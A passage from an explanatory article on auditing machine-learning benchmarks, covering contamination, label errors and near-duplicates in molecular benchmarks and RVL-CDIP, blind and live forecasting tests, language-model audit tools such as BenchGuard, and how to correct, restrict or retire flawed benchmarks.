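| Test group | Scans | Best entry | Its Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital, mostly the same cancers | 50 | The organisers' baseline | 0.85 |
| Same hospital, other cancers | 25 | Blackbean | 0.53 |
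| A hospital in Munich, similar cancers | 25 | Isensee | 0.76 |
| Children in Essen | 50 | Blackbean | 0.45 |
| Munich, with a different radioactive tracer | 50 | Isensee | 0.28 |

BAMF Health won the competition without leading any group on Dice. The move to Munich hurt performance far less than the change of patients or tracer, so "another hospital" is too vague a description of a test. On one of the three metrics, the average over all 200 scans mostly reflected the tracer group, because models marked so much healthy tissue on those scans, often hundreds of millilitres per patient. An auditor who reads only the overall column, without ranking each group separately, will miss this.

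Testing on cases from after the training period is the closest substitute for waiting for new data, but hindsight can bias the test. Someone developing a method to predict hospital admissions in 2024 may already know that the year had a bad flu season and choose the method accordingly. Records also change later, for example when clerks correct diagnosis codes after a patient goes home or a statistics office revises its early estimates. A fair test gives the model only the data as it stood on the prediction date. Moving the cut-off between training and test data forward several times and ranking the models each time also helps, because a single period may suit one model by chance.

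In blind contests such as CASP, entrants submit predicted protein structures before laboratories publish the measured ones, so the answers cannot influence the predictions. Independent assessors then compare the two. At CASP14 in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, so far ahead of the other groups that no sensible ranking rule would have changed the winner. However, blind contests have few targets, which depend on what laboratories happen to be working on, and a close finish is as uncertain as it would be in any other test.

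**Live forecasting.** Weather forecasters face a blind test every day. During a hurricane, the US National Hurricane Center publishes a forecast every six hours, with the storm's expected position up to five days ahead. Its staff later score each forecast, usually by the distance between the predicted position and their best reconstruction of where the storm actually was. They score competing models on the same forecasts, so the comparison is paired, and include a simple statistical baseline that uses only the storm's recent motion and the behaviour of past storms. AI models went through this kind of test in the 2026 hurricane season, on storms that had not yet happened when developers trained them, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

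A live season can still mislead because it contains few independent cases. An average Atlantic season has about 14 named storms. Each storm produces dozens of forecasts, but they share the same winds and tend to go wrong together, so the auditor should resample whole storms, as with whole patients. Suppose model A's average error is 5 kilometres smaller than model B's on 11 storms and 100 kilometres larger on a twelfth. Averaged over the 12 storms, B's error is nearly 4 kilometres smaller, but dropping the twelfth storm puts A ahead. An emergency manager may still prefer B if a 100-kilometre miss would mean evacuating the wrong stretch of coast.

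## Complete audits, by hand and by software

Benchmarks often have several defects at once, and fixing one can change the effect of another. A complete audit therefore requires running the checks together and then deciding what to do with the results. Two audits published in 2026 did this for widely used benchmarks, one in drug discovery and one in document processing.

### Fifty-one molecular benchmarks

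*Auditing widely used biomolecular benchmarks reveals systematic data inconsistencies* (Schuh, Daniluk and Sieber, 2026) applies one program to 51 benchmark configurations, some of which are different splits of the same data. Twenty-two came from the Therapeutics Data Commons, nine from MoleculeNet and seven from Polaris, a newer platform for benchmarks of drug properties. The other 13 contain pairs of drugs and target proteins. The program puts every molecule into a standard form and then applies fixed rules.

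| Check | What the program flags |
|---|---|
| Contamination | The same molecule in the test portion and in the training or validation portion |
| Near match | Two molecules that score at least 0.9 on any one of three measures: shared substructures, ring skeleton or SMILES text |
| Label conflict | One molecule with two different classes, or with two numerical labels at least three standard deviations apart |
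| Activity cliff | Two near matches whose labels disagree by the same standard |

Activity cliffs are often real chemistry, since a small change to a molecule can destroy its effect.

The rule for numerical conflicts is very lenient. If drug strengths have a standard deviation of one unit on the logarithmic scale, two measurements of the same molecule must differ a thousandfold before the program flags them. The tenfold disagreements that Landrum and Riniker found to be common in merged ChEMBL data would all pass. The rule for ring skeletons is too strict. Aspirin and paracetamol each have a single six-membered ring, so the program would treat them as near matches.

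| Collection | Average similarity of a test molecule to its nearest training molecule | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 0.49 | Contamination in one dataset, no label conflicts |
| Therapeutics Data Commons | 0.56 | Frequent contamination, up to 4.95% in a dataset on how fast liver cells clear drugs |
| MoleculeNet | 0.59 | Many activity cliffs, and label conflicts of up to 0.74%, in ClinTox |
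| Drug–target pairs | 0.78 | The same drugs and proteins recur throughout, but at most 0.17% of exact pairs do |

Polaris looks cleanest, but all seven of its datasets have numerical labels, so only the lenient rule applied to them. The overlap in the drug–target data is a defect only if the written claim is about new drugs or new proteins.

Nearly all of these datasets had documented sources and reproducible splits, so they would have passed a provenance check.

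### Damaging the data on purpose

To see how such defects affect scores, Schuh and colleagues added them to 41 datasets at levels from 1 to 100 per cent. They trained a random forest, another tree-based method called LightGBM and a small neural network on each dataset, and compared every run with a run of the same model without the defects. The table gives the average changes in AUROC on the 27 datasets with yes-or-no labels.

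| Damage | What the full dose means | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Label conflicts | Every training molecule gets a copy with the opposite label | −0.317 |
| Random labels | Every training label is redrawn at random | −0.329 |
| Activity cliffs | Labels are set against those of a similar molecule, where one exists | −0.023 |
| Contamination | Every test molecule joins the training data with its label | +0.177 |

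The large changes come from extreme corruption of the data. If each molecule appears once as toxic and once as non-toxic, a model has nothing to learn and the AUROC should fall to 0.5. If the whole test set is in the training data, the AUROC should rise to nearly 1. All three large figures are consistent with an average AUROC of about 0.82 on clean data. The experiment therefore confirms the direction of each effect but does not estimate the harm from a conflict rate of 0.74 per cent, the highest the audit found.

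The results for numerical labels are harder to use. Schuh and colleagues report that conflicts raised the average error by 6.53 and contamination lowered it by 11.37. These averages mix datasets in different units, such as solubility on a logarithmic scale and protein binding in per cent, so the datasets with the largest values dominate them.

### Re-scoring the same predictions

Damaged training data can lower every model's score without changing their order, so Schuh and colleagues ran a second experiment on 28 datasets to test rankings. They trained six models once and scored the same predictions on different selections, or panels, of test molecules.

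Of the test molecules, 59.2 per cent were clean. Another 31.5 per cent shared a ring system with a training molecule, 7.1 per cent were close relatives of one, and 1.3 per cent were exact copies of one. The remaining 0.9 per cent had duplicate or conflicting labels.

When models were scored only on clean molecules, the original leader stayed first in 23 of the 28 datasets. On average it came first in 82 per cent of the clean panels. Exact copies and conflicting labels had therefore seldom decided the winner, which is plausible because together they made up about 2 per cent of the test molecules. The 28 datasets are not fully independent, however, because the FreeSolv data on hydration energy and AstraZeneca's lipophilicity measurements are in both MoleculeNet and the Therapeutics Data Commons, so each counts twice.

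Other panels changed the order much more. Conflict-enriched panels could be built for 14 datasets, and in 12 of them the original leader came first less than half the time. The average Kendall's tau between the new order and the original was 0.33, which for six models means that about five of the 15 pairs swapped order on average.

Schuh and colleagues call this their clearest sign of harm from a specific defect, but chance may explain much of it. A panel contains no molecule twice, so it has to be smaller than the test set to differ from it, and small panels can reorder models by chance. Two of the six models were also tuned versions of two others, which makes close scores likely. The researchers drew random panels of the same size as a control, and these were unstable too, but the main article gives no tau for them. A tau of 0.8 for the random panels would mean that the conflicts caused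 most of the reordering, while a tau of 0.4 would mean that they added little.

The results for close relatives suggest that panel size matters a good deal. When each dataset kept its existing share of copies and close relatives, tau with the original ranking was 0.54. Raising that share to 75 per cent lowered tau only to 0.47, so most of the disagreement was already present at the existing share.

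The experiment supports the modest conclusion that the top model's rank on these datasets often depends on which molecules happen to be in the test set. It does not establish that label conflicts, at the rates found in practice, reorder leaderboards. An auditor who repeats the experiment should publish the tau for random panels beside every other tau.

### Four hundred thousand scanned pages

Larson and Leach spent far more effort on a single benchmark, RVL-CDIP, whose scanned pages fall into 16 categories such as letters, invoices and CVs. They surveyed 34 papers that report results on it, and 23 of those use no other benchmark for document classification.

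**Labels.** RVL-CDIP came without definitions of its categories, so the researchers read 16,000 pages and wrote their own. Seven student volunteers then spent about two years comparing all 400,000 pages with the definitions. The project leader rechecked every page that a volunteer marked as wrong or unsure, but only a sample of those marked as right. Of all the labels, 10.5 per cent failed the check: 5.2 per cent of the pages fit no category, 3.8 per cent belong in a different one and 1.5 per cent fit more than one.

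The leading published model has a reported error of 1.2 per cent, about a ninth of that rate, so its score partly reflects how well it reproduces the original filing, including the mistakes. Another team would draw some category boundaries differently, especially between letters and memos.

A search for identical images misses near-duplicates, such as two scans of one page that differ in dirt and tilt. To find them, Larson and Leach used an image model to pick the ten most similar training pages for each test page. They counted a pair as a near-duplicate if at least 100 visual details matched and the texts were also similar. On 1,472 pairs they had judged by hand, the method found 82.9 per cent of the true matches and accepted no false ones.

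This method flags 35.2 per cent of the test pages as having a near-duplicate in training. The rate for validation pages is 35.4 per cent, which means the repetition was in the collection before anyone split it, and a new random split would not remove it. The count includes forms that share a template but have different contents. That overlap may be realistic for a company whose future invoices will use the same templates.

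During the tobacco lawsuits, lawyers stamped an identification code on nearly every page. Pages with neighbouring codes tend to be of the same type, perhaps because offices filed them together. A classifier that used only the codes was right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for guessing. The file names in the public release contain the codes, and a classifier that used those names was right 68.8 per cent of the time.

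Erasing the codes from the test pages lowered the scores of image models by 3.1 to 4.8 points. Donut, a published model that reads text directly from the image, dropped 11 points. Four image models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP improved slightly, so the pages had not become harder to classify. An auditor can use models that were not trained on the benchmark as a control whenever removing a cue might also damage the evidence needed for classification.

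RVL-CDIP contains images but no machine-readable text, so each team that wants text has to choose and run a text-recognition program. Larson and Leach trained identical models on the output of Tesseract, a free program, and Textract, a paid Amazon service.

| Model | With Tesseract | With Textract |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (reads the words) | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| LayoutLM (reads the words and their positions) | 89.4% | 93.5% |

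LayoutLM beats BERT when both use Tesseract and when both use Textract. But if one team publishes LayoutLM with Tesseract and another publishes BERT with Textract, BERT appears to win by three points. Successive versions of LayoutLM differ by only 0.2 to 0.8 points. Of the 23 papers that needed a text-recognition program, four did not clearly name the one they used.

### Why scores rose after every repair

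Larson and Leach then repaired the defects one at a time and together, and retrained 13 models. Each column in the table adds a repair to those in the column before it. All the models that read text used Textract.

| Model | Original benchmark | Labels corrected in training and test | Near-duplicates also removed from the test | Codes also erased everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 (words, positions and image) | 94.8% | 97.5% | 96.6% | 96.5% |
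| Linear model on text and image features | 93.1% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| BERT | 92.3% | 95.7% | 93.8% | 93.4% |
| AlexNet (image only) | 89.3% | 92.8% | 90.4% | 90.2% |

All 13 models ended 0.9 to 2.9 points above their original scores, even though they could no longer gain points from duplicates and codes. Correcting the labels raised scores by 2.7 to 4.5 points. Removing the duplicates then lowered them by 0.9 to 3.1 points, and erasing the codes lowered them by at most 0.4.

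Correcting the labels raised scores so much because models had done badly on the faulty pages. The review marked 4,719 of the 40,000 test pages as mislabelled or unclear. Calculations from the published scores suggest that LayoutLMv3 matched the recorded label on about 77 per cent of these pages and 97.2 per cent of the rest. The researchers could assign a new category to only 1,166 of the faulty pages and removed the other 3,553. Part of the rise therefore comes from dropping pages that had no clearly right answer, and does not show that the models are better than people thought.

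Correcting the test labels without retraining had a different result. LayoutLMv3, the stronger model, had learned labelling errors that the original test counted as correct. It still predicted the old label on 75.8 per cent of the relabelled pages, and so scored 0.2 points lower than on the original benchmark. A simple model that counts words predicted the old label on 56.8 per cent of those pages and gained 2.2 points.

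Making all three repairs together also gave a result 1.2 to 1.8 points higher than the sum of their separate effects across the 13 models. For BERT, correcting the labels alone gave +3.3 points, erasing the codes alone −0.9 and removing the duplicates alone −3.0. These sum to −0.6, but all three repairs together gave +1.1.

Most of the difference arises because the defects overlap. Faulty or unclear labels are more common on pages without a near-duplicate in training (13.1 per cent) than on pages with one (9.4 per cent). Removing the duplicates leaves a test with a higher share of bad labels, so some of the drop in scores that seems to come from losing familiar pages comes from those labels. The codes also interact with the labels, because models used the codes largely to reproduce labels that the page itself did not support. Erasing the codes lowered image models' scores by 11.6 to 18.3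 points on the 3,553 pages that the researchers later removed, compared with 2.2 to 3.6 points on the others. An auditor who can't test every combination should correct the labels first and then measure the other defects.

The repair barely changed the ranking of the 13 models. LayoutLMv3 stayed first, and only five or six of the 78 pairs of models in the published table changed order, which gives a tau of about 0.86. Donut, which the researchers did not retrain, fell from 95.2 per cent on the original benchmark, above LayoutLMv3, to 86.0 per cent on the repaired test, below all 13. That comparison is not a fair test of Donut's design, but it matters to a company that plans to use the published model unchanged.

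The model ranking changed much more on pages from other sources. Larson and Leach collected 1,002 newer documents with no link to the tobacco industry. LayoutLMv3 trained on the original labels scored 83.7 per cent on them, behind five of the other retrained models, including the one based on word counts. After training on corrected labels, it scored 97.2 per cent, almost level with the best. Most of that gain came from handwritten pages, which it had usually misclassified. Testing only on the repaired test set would have understated how much the wrong training labels mattered.

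LayoutLMv3, LayoutLM and one of the image models had been pretrained on the archive from which RVL-CDIP comes, including the test pages and their codes. The audit did not measure how much this contributed to their results.

### Software that reads the benchmark

Most auditors cannot draw on two years of volunteer work. Newer tools use a language model to look for contradictions between a task's instruction, reference solution and scoring script.

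BenchGuard, the tool that Tu and colleagues used to find the 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, audits each task with one request to a model. The model checks the reference solution, the scoring, the instruction and the software environment, merges findings that a single repair would fix, and returns each finding with a severity, a confidence and the supporting lines of code. ScienceAgentBench is a poor test of how many defects BenchGuard misses, because the tool itself found the 12 known defects.

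BIXBench is a better test because experts had independently reviewed 50 of its bioinformatics tasks and revised 17. The revisions covered 24 separate issues. The best single model identified 13 of these, and five models together identified 20. The full audit with five models cost $14.38, or about 29 cents per task.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that can search a benchmark's files on its own, run commands and, where records exist, read what models did when they attempted the task. The table compares the two tools, both using Claude Opus 4.6. Recall is the share of known defects that a tool found, and precision is the share of its findings that matched a known defect.

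| Tool | Benchmark | Known defects | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchGuard | BIXBench | 24, from expert reviewers | 54% | 39% |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | BIXBench | 24, from expert reviewers | 63% | 50% |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | Terminal-Bench 2 | 21, from the benchmark's maintainers | 67% | 58% |

Given the recall figures, a single run that finds no defects is weak evidence that the benchmark has none. The precision figures are too low because a correct finding counts as a false positive whenever the human reviewers overlooked the same defect. In one BIXBench task, the reference solution drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five of BenchGuard's models reported this defect, which the experts had missed.

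Wang and colleagues ran their tool on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found at least one major issue in 25.7 per cent of the tasks. The rate was 13.2 per cent in mathematics and 41.5 per cent in medicine. The flagged tasks are not necessarily independent mistakes. Three of the 17 medical benchmarks supplied 47 per cent of the flagged medical tasks, and in one of them the tool flagged 195 of the 200 tasks it checked, which could be the result of a single fault in a shared template or scoring script.

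### Why a flag is not yet an error

Wang and colleagues had people review 56 of the major findings from 12 prominent benchmarks. The reviewers fully confirmed 73 per cent and at least partly confirmed 91 per cent. With only 56 findings reviewed, the 73 per cent figure could easily be off by 12 points.

A tool's precision, the share of its flagged tasks that are actually defective, also depends on how common defects are in the benchmark, just as a medical test's precision depends on how common the disease is. If a tool finds 80 per cent of defective tasks and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound ones, its precision is about 89 per cent on a benchmark where half the tasks are defective, but only about 30 per cent where 5 per cent are.

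| Among 1,000 tasks | Carelessly built benchmark | Carefully built benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Defective tasks | 250 | 50 |
| Defective tasks flagged | 200 | 40 |
| Sound tasks flagged | 75 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 73% | 30% |

On the careful benchmark, deleting every flagged task would remove more than twice as many sound tasks as defective ones.

A flag can also be accurate without describing an error. Tu and colleagues sorted the 272 BIXBench findings that matched none of the experts' revisions. Many were complaints about scoring with no demonstrated effect on a score, objections to defensible scientific choices, or requests for information that the testing software already supplied. Twenty-four described a contradiction that would change the answer, and these involved five tasks. Sorting all 272 took less than an hour. Fixed rules like those in the molecular audit call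 for the same caution, because a repeated drug may not be a defect.

There is less evidence about rankings than about flags. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and by 9.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2. Wang and colleagues report that rankings also shifted and give an example, but their main text contains no measure of the shift, such as tau. Higher scores are weak evidence of a better benchmark, since removing any set of tasks that models tend to fail will raise them. The risk of flagging tasks because models failed them is greatest when the tool has read the failed attempts. The researchers tested for this and report that failures did not account for the extra findings. An auditor can check by removing an equal number of unflagged tasks with the same failure rate and comparing the two rankings.

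A sensible approach is to have software read everything and experts judge what it flags, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample lets the experts estimate how much the software missed. Auditors can also measure this by planting twenty known defects, such as a wrong file name or a flipped label, and counting how many the software reports.

Experts can also save time by reading only the pages needed to test the claim. The RVL-CDIP test portion is a tenth of the collection, so at the same pace the seven volunteers could have checked it in about ten weeks. Checking only the pages on which two given models disagree would take even less time. The longer audit was needed to correct the training labels, which mattered a great deal on documents from outside the collection.

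### Correct, re-score, restrict or retire

| What the audit found | What to do |
|---|---|
| Items with a wrong answer and a known right one | Correct them, give the benchmark a new version number and re-score every model |
| Items with no defensible answer | Remove them in the new version, and publish the list |
| Defects concentrated in some items or affecting only some uses | Restrict the claim to what the sound items support |
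| Errors or leakage too widespread to repair, with gaps between models smaller than their effect | Retire the benchmark for that comparison |

A person has to decide each correction, because a repair changes what the task measures. In the BIXBench task with the two missing samples, the maintainers could either mention the removal in the instruction or restore the samples, and the correct answer depends on which they choose. They should choose without knowing which models would benefit. Reviewing only the items where a favoured model disagrees with the label would also bias the new version towards that model.

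The corrected version needs its own name so that nobody compares old scores with new ones. Epoch AI did this when it repaired FrontierMath. Re-scoring takes little work if someone kept the models' answers, but often nobody did. For 26 of the 34 papers in the RVL-CDIP survey, Larson and Leach found no downloadable classifier to test on the corrected labels. The three highest published scores come from those papers, so the top of the leaderboard cannot be corrected without retraining those models.

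The evidence may support only a restricted claim. In RVL-CDIP, emails and handwritten pages have few near-duplicates, but almost a third of the labels in the letter category are wrong, so a study of letters needs other data. Because of the overlap in the drug–target benchmarks, they support claims about familiar proteins but not about new ones.

People disagree about whether to retire flawed benchmarks. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, although human reviewers had already screened its tasks. Its reasons included tests that reject correct repairs and contamination from training data. Larson and Leach advise against retiring RVL-CDIP because no other document benchmark of its size exists and papers would lose their only common measure.

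Both positions are reasonable, because the decision depends on which models are being compared. LayoutLMv3 beats the word-counting model by about six points on RVL-CDIP both before and after the repairs, so the benchmark can separate those two. It can't rank models that differ by half a point when the choice of text-recognition program moves scores by four to eight points. The case for retirement is stronger for SWE-bench Verified, because public discussion of the tasks keeps entering new models' training data, and correcting the labels can't undo that.

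### What to publish

REFORMS, a checklist that Kapoor, Narayanan and 17 other researchers published in 2024, has 32 questions in eight groups for scientists who use machine learning to support a claim. The groups also make a good outline for an audit report.

| Group in REFORMS | What to report about the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Study design | The written claim and the target population |
| Computational reproducibility | The exact data version, the code, the software versions and a script that regenerates the scores |
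| Data quality | Who collected the data and why, what each label means, and the label error rate with the method used to measure it |
| Data preprocessing | The rules for standardising items, and every removed item with the reason |
| Modelling | The split, the baselines and the tuning effort for each model |
| Data leakage | The similarity threshold, the number of matches and the score of a method that only looks up neighbours |
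| Metrics and uncertainty | The reason for the metric, the confidence intervals and the test used for each gap |
| Generalisability | Results on data from elsewhere, and the cases where the claim is known to fail |

REFORMS is meant for individual studies, so an audit report needs some additions. It should give the ranking before and after each repair, and after all the repairs together. It should also list the flags that reviewers rejected, because the next auditor will run similar software and get many of the same ones. The most useful addition is each model's answer to every test item, which would let others re-score the model whenever someone corrects the labels. For RVL-CDIP, that would be a file of 40,000 category names per model, small enough to attach to any paper.

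Some material found in an audit should stay private. Larson and Leach found personal data on 15,956 pages of RVL-CDIP, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers. They replaced the data with invented details of the same type before releasing the corrected collection, and withheld the locations of the originals because the old version is still online. The replacement did not change a classifier's answers on any of the 445 CVs they tested.
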